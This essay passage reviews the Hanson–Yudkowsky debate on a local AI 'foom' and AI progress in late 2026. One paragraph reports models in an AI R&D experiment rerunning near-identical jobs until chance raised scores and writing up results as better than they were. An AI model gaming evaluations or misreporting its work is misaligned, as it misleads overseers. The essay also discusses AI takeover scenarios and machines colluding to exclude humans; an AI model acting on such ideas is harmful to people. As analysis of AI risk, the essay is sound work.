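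The story shows that a new kind of mind need not depend on old tools, but it gives little indication of how long the change would take. By Yudkowsky's own dating, people took about fifty thousand years to get from the rise of human intelligence to modern industry. At a millionfold speedup, seventy-two hours would feel like about 8,200 years to the machine, but the laboratory work would still take three days. A plan requiring a hundred such rounds of experiments would take most of a year. These delays would give rivals time to catch up, though the rivals would face them too.

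Hanson did not rely on the objection. He said he would fear any box with as much mental capacity as the rest of civilisation, and that the real question was how it would get that capacity.

### The gaps between developers in late 2026

The leading AI developers of late 2026 are very large companies, and no small team has overtaken them. Computing power is also concentrated. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) estimate in *The Epoch Brief* that 72% of the world's AI computing power since 2022 had gone to the United States and about 10% to China.

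The companies' public models are close together, and the lead changes quickly. When Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests AI models, introduced a new version of its index on 27 October, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 led with 58 points, followed by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with 57. Google's best model had 50. Three weeks later, Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) placed three newer models above Opus 5.5. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 was first, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra was second, and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon was third with 60 points. Different models also lead in different areas, as Hanson would have expected. For example, GPT-6.2 Astra ranked first in the robotics tests.

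Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are a few months behind closed models. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured each open model's lag by how long ago a closed model had first reached the same score. On 3 December the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind. Several earlier releases had been between 71 and 175 days behind at release. The gap is wider on some tests. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reported a lag of six to seven months in cybersecurity. When Artificial Analysis moved to an index that relied more on private tests, the open models' deficit grew from 3 points to 12.

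These lags fit Hanson's picture of leakage better than Yudkowsky's picture of one project far ahead. But they measure the time between public releases, and Raschka notes that the companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. The relevant gap for Yudkowsky's scenario is between the companies' best systems, including private ones.

Companies also guard their methods. In autumn 2026, Anthropic let METR, a group that evaluates AI systems, study how much AI was speeding up the company's research. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to protect "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Yudkowsky expected this kind of secrecy. He was also closer to the truth about what firms would build. One company's model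 now does many kinds of mental work, while Hanson expected such breadth to come from a great many firms.

### Is AI speeding up its own development?

If AI does more of the research that produces the next AI, a lead of a few months could grow. OpenAI wrote in *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026) that it had built an "automated research intern", which carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction. It aims to build an automated researcher by March 2028. In November, OpenAI estimated in *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) that its agents had completed 46% of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. Udinmwen (2026) reported in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that the agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of tasks that involved writing code for inference (running finished models).

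Completing tasks is easier than having new ideas. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) asked two models to invent a training method as good as one that human researchers had recently published and the models had not seen. Each model had 3,000 hours on specialised chips. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol apparently copied older methods and achieved 15% of the human method's gain, after an adjustment for its slower training. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 produced no real improvement. Both models repeated nearly identical runs until chance gave them a better score, and their write-ups made the results look better than they were. The experiment tested only one invention, and Owen and Bye also found that recent models did far better than models from a year earlier would have done.

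*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its earlier pace, and that METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI. The figure fell to 1.4 times when METR included other companies' models. Anthropic may be pulling away, but *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) gives two other explanations from METR. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or its models may be less tuned to the tests than other companies' models.

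In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) used METR's figures to revise their forecasts. They now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows down, meaning roughly AI good enough that a company would rather rely on it alone than employ the world's best human researchers without any AI. If one company gets there first, the value of its lead will depend on how much faster research becomes and how soon the others follow. Ho and colleagues estimated that training efficiency improves sixfold each year. At that rate, a company with a 93-day lead could train models about 1.6 times as efficiently as its rivals. If research ran ten times as fast, a 93-day lead would raise that to nearly 100 times, but if the lead also became ten times shorter, the advantage would still be about 1.6 times.

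The close race between the leading AI companies in late 2026 does not test the motion. Yudkowsky expected one project to pull away only after its AI could take over the work of improving itself, and Hanson expected no project to pull away at all, so both views allow a close race before that point. Nobody has yet observed what happens after it. At OpenAI, people still set the research priorities and judge which results to pursue.

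## How far had each man moved since 2008, and did the audience move?

Neither man had moved much on the main question. By 7 December 2008, in *Wrapping Up*, Hanson was already asking how powerful architecture is and how quickly anyone could find insights into it, and they were still arguing about that at Jane Street. Readers can see which of their 2011 statements were new by comparing them with the closing posts of the 2008 exchange, collected in Hanson and Yudkowsky.

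### What Hanson conceded

On stage Hanson agreed that somebody should work on Yudkowsky's scenario. He had written in December 2008 that "someone should be working on such plans", even if the chance of needing them was small. Both times he complained that people who overestimate this scenario neglect others. In 2008 he compared it to global warming, which he thought was real but took too much attention from other future problems.

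His remark that the whole world might grow very quickly was not new either. He had forecast such growth in 2008, and in *Wrapping Up* he imagined an AI industry that grew very quickly without any one project getting far ahead.

On emulations he did move. In *Emulations Go Foom* (2008) he found it hard to see how the leading project could be much more than a year ahead. Its owners might make trillions, and a leading nation might dominate the world as Britain once had. Carl Shulman replied the same day with a small model. Let s be the number of researcher-years already spent on improving emulations, h the available hardware, and e the number of emulated researchers that one unit of hardware can run. Then

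ds/dt = h · e(s).

Better software adds only a few researchers when h is small, and progress may fade. When h is large, it adds a huge number, who improve the software again, and progress explodes. Hanson called this "a basic economic confusion" because getting rich from emulations doesn't give anyone a special advantage in making cheaper ones.

In 2011 Hanson himself raised the danger of a hardware overhang. He still expected the first emulations to be expensive, as his 2008 post had assumed, but he now accepted that one team could gain a sudden advantage if they were cheap, which is close to what Shulman had argued. This is the clearest change of view by either man, though Hanson left it out of *Debating Yudkowsky*, the summary he posted four days later.

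Hanson also dropped an earlier criticism. In 2008 he had warned that most people would see a plan to build a world-conquering AI as an act of war, and he had mocked Yudkowsky's hopes as a story about making "a God to rule us all". At Jane Street he joked about Bond villains instead, and said he was glad Yudkowsky was the one working on the problem.

### What Yudkowsky changed

Yudkowsky's case had changed less than it appeared to. In 2008 he had based it on optimisation power, a process's ability to hit a tiny target in a huge space of possibilities. Evolution and human engineers both have this ability. In Kaj Sotala's summary of the theory, the speed of progress depends on the resources a process has, how efficiently it uses them, and how easy it is to find improvements near its current position. Evolution rarely changes how it works, so its efficiency has stayed roughly constant for long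 periods, while a self-improving AI could keep becoming more efficient.

On stage Yudkowsky hardly used this vocabulary. He talked about chimpanzees, genes and neurons, and mentioned self-improvement mainly in his opening and closing remarks. But he had already compared four chimpanzees with one human, and transistors with neurons, in *True Sources of Disagreement* (2008), so what he changed was his emphasis. That was probably sensible, since Hanson had spent much of 2008 objecting that nobody else had tested the theory of optimisation.

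In 2008 Yudkowsky asked how much of AI came down to large insights and how much was "unavoidable nitty-gritty", but he published no number. In the 2011 debate he guessed that AI needed about ten more insights. When Hanson later said that a takeover would require a lot of powerful insights, Yudkowsky answered that "you just need one or two". Later still he imagined a private group with five insights while industry published another ten. These figures can be reconciled, because building a working AI may take many more insights than putting it ahead of people. But he did not explain them that way, and they look like rough guesses.

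Yudkowsky was also less specific about speed. In *What I Think, If Not Why* (2008) he wrote that a foom lasting two years would still support his argument. Hanson replied that if the AI became visible after one year, the world might have another year to destroy it. Yudkowsky thought keeping a project secure for two years would be difficult but "hardly unheard-of". At Jane Street, Hanson repeatedly described a takeover within weeks, and Yudkowsky neither corrected him nor gave his own figure. The audience therefore heard a more extreme claim than Yudkowsky's argument required.

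Yudkowsky's 2011 concession about a 10% lead applied only to winning customers, and he did not take back his earlier argument about research. In 2008 he had said that whoever makes the cheapest emulations also gets the cheapest research, and that this advantage "snowballs". Hanson replied that a company using its own emulations gives up the rent that others would pay for them, so they are not really cheap. Shulman pointed out that a company might lose its secret design by selling it, and so might do better to keep its emulations for its own use.

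### Why the disagreement was embarrassing

Yudkowsky told the audience that it was "really quite embarrassing" for him and Hanson to disagree at all. Both knew the mathematician Robert Aumann's theorem that two perfectly rational people who start with the same beliefs cannot keep disagreeing about a probability once their estimates are common knowledge. Common knowledge means that each knows the other's estimate, knows that the other knows, and so on. The theorem holds because a rational person's opinion is evidence.

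In *The Mechanics of Disagreement* (2008) Yudkowsky used the example of a fair coin that has already landed. Suppose Ann says there is an 80% chance that it came up heads, so her evidence favours heads by 4 to 1. Bob hears this and says 25%, which is odds of 1 to 3. If Bob has taken full account of Ann's evidence, his own must favour tails by 12 to 1, and Ann should accept his answer. But if Bob trusts Ann less and counts her evidence as only 2 to 1, his own favours tails by just 6 to 1. If Ann is sure that her 4 to 1 was right, she should combine it with his 6 to 1 and arrive at 40%. (Yudkowsky's post gives 57%, which does not follow from his odds.)

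A lasting disagreement can depend on how much each person trusts the other's reasoning. Yudkowsky listed three excuses for continuing to disagree: the other person's arguments are clearly wrong, he clearly hasn't absorbed your arguments, or he clearly trusts himself too much. He added that creationists use all three against scientists. Hanson replied that if you knew your opponent would keep disagreeing only when one of the three was clearly true of you, you should treat his continued disagreement as a reason to back down.

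The statistician Olle Häggström, in *Reading the Hanson-Yudkowsky debate* (2013), was less troubled. Aumann's theorem assumes that both people start with the same beliefs, and nobody has shown which starting beliefs are correct, so two people could disagree without either being irrational. This is a good reason not to be embarrassed by the disagreement, but it doesn't help anyone decide who is right. Neither man gave a probability for a local explosion on stage, so it is impossible to say whether their estimates had moved closer since 2008.

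### The question they did not reach

Yudkowsky pointed out at the end of the debate that they had never discussed whether an explosion shared by many projects would also be bad for people. They had argued about this in 2008, when Hanson wrote that AIs would need laws and property rights to keep the peace among themselves, and that exterminating humans would threaten those institutions. Yudkowsky answered that machines able to inspect one another's source code could easily agree to exclude humans and keep the laws for themselves. Shulman claimed that most genocides of the previous hundred years had targeted an unusually prosperous minority, which is roughly what humans would be in a world of poor but numerous emulations. Hanson said that Shulman's comments sounded like "crazy paranoid rants", and that war was rare and becoming rarer.

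With this left out, a person could vote against the motion and still expect humans to lose everything. Yudkowsky even mildly preferred a local explosion. He told the audience he would like more secrecy because it favoured "localized concentrations of intelligence", which made him feel slightly better about the outcome.

### The vote

| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| For the motion (Yudkowsky) | 45 | 32 | −13 |
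| Against the motion (Hanson) | 40 | 33 | −7 |
| Votes recorded | 85 | 65 | −20 |
| Share for the motion | 52.9% | 49.2% | −3.7 points |

The moderator described the count as a "highly unscientific tally with a number of problems", then declared "against" the winner. One problem was that the moderator had asked people to hand in their second votes while the audience was still asking questions, so the vote came before the closing statements. Another was the twenty missing votes. The moderator took them to mean that more people were undecided, but some people may not have handed in a slip.

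The totals do not show who changed sides. Perhaps nobody did, and thirteen of Yudkowsky's supporters and seven of his opponents did not vote the second time. Or all 65 people in the second vote could have switched, 33 one way and 32 the other, if they had all voted in the first. The shift is also small enough to be due to chance. If twenty of the original 85 voters had dropped out at random, at least thirteen of them would have been Yudkowsky's supporters about one time in six.

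Hanson did not make much of the result. In *Debating Yudkowsky* he put "won" in quotation marks and wrote that "contrarians usually 'win' such debates". He had "won" an earlier debate with the economist Bryan Caplan in the same sense, trailing 42–10 before it and 25–20 after. His explanation fits the Caplan debate well, because he began with little support and doubled it, but it fits Jane Street badly, because the audience was almost evenly divided at the start and he finished with fewer votes than he began with.

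### What listeners and readers thought

On Yudkowsky's own site, one listener found Hanson much more effective because he summarised each of Yudkowsky's arguments fairly before answering it, though the listener admitted having favoured Hanson's view beforehand. Another thought Hanson had conceded too much by accepting that cheap, human-level emulations could give one team a huge advantage. If other projects still had only chimpanzee-level machines, the first team to reach human level might take over even though everyone had been improving gradually. The objection is good, but it depends on the last step being large, which Hanson accepted for emulations and denied for other kinds of AI.

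Two longer reactions followed the ebook's release in 2013. Writing for Econlib (2013), Caplan agreed with Hanson that a superintelligence would arrive gradually and in many places if it arrived at all, but he doubted that it would. He argued that clever people do not keep getting cleverer, even when they study intelligence for a living, and that processes that feed on themselves eventually level off. Neither point is strong. People cannot edit their own brains, as several of his readers replied, and a process that levels off may do so far above the human level.

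Häggström was "somewhat more convinced" by Yudkowsky for most of the book. He wrote that Hanson preferred to extend past trends while Yudkowsky reasoned from how things work, and that a handful of jumps in economic growth was too little data to extrapolate from. But he thought Hanson's example of Douglas Engelbart's computer tools still needed a better answer. If writing takes up 2% of research time, even a perfect word processor saves no more than 2%, and the feedback soon dies out. If thinking takes up 90%, an AI that thinks instantly makes research ten times as fast, and the remaining 10% then limits further gains. Häggström suggested that the AI might speed up that part too, but asked why the same could not be said of word processors.

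### What each man has said since

In June 2012 Yudkowsky complained about "reference class tennis", in which each side names a favourite comparison and insists that the future must resemble it. He said Hanson's was "the industrial … and farming revolutions". He preferred his conversations with the philosopher Nick Bostrom, in which they proposed a particular AI design and tried to work out what it would do.

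Hanson replied in *Foom Debate, Again* (2013) that he had never claimed there was one true comparison, and repeated his preference for concepts that economists had already tested. He granted that an AI's ability to redesign itself would be a new factor. But he argued that dozens of factors had come and gone over the past few million years while growth had jumped only three times, so one more was unlikely to cause a foom. This reply is weaker than it looks, because the odds depend on how finely history is divided into factors, and because it leaves open whether redesigning minds is an ordinary factor, the question Yudkowsky had raised.

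Yudkowsky's fullest answer was *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), the last chapter of the ebook. It concerns the returns on an AI's reinvested thinking, meaning how much additional thinking the AI would gain by working on better hardware or algorithms for itself. Yudkowsky had offered evidence in 2008 that such returns would be high. Human brains are about three times as large as expected for a primate of our size, and evolution did not take increasingly long to make each advance towards them. He concluded that better brains had not met diminishing returns up to the human level. Hanson wrote at the time that he had "yet to comprehend this argument". The argument does show that evolution kept finding improvements, but an AI would have to find its own, and they might get harder to find faster than the AI got better at looking.

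In *Foom Update* (2022), Hanson still thought foom possible but unlikely, and did not think recent AI had made it more likely. He argued that the new systems did almost nothing to improve themselves, that their values were simple and separate from the rest of the system, and that the best were not much better than the second and third best. He did give architecture more credit than before. In 2011 he had written that it deserved "only small credit" for recent successes, and now he saw "a substantial influence", though perhaps no more than in earlier AI. His point about self-improvement has held up least well, since AI agents now do part of the research at the companies that build them.

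Hanson has been consistent about how much effort AI risk deserves. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, from September 2019, he said it was the wrong time to put a lot of work into it, because people would know more later and see concrete signs of trouble before it was too late. That is compatible with his view in 2008 and 2011 that somebody should be working on it.

Yudkowsky's forecast has changed less than his advice. In 2025 he and Nate Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. According to Asterisk's *More Was Possible*, roughly the first two thirds of the book repeat the story that he and others told between 2005 and 2008, in which foom warps whatever values the programmers tried to give the AI. The review includes in that story the conclusion that "our only hope is not to try". But in December 2008 Yudkowsky still described a "desired case" in which programmers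 with deep insight built a safe AI, and in 2011 his institute was keeping its best ideas private for its own project. By April 2022 he had given up on that plan. He announced, in what was ostensibly an April Fool's joke, that MIRI's new strategy was "death with dignity" (Kraus 2025, *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*).
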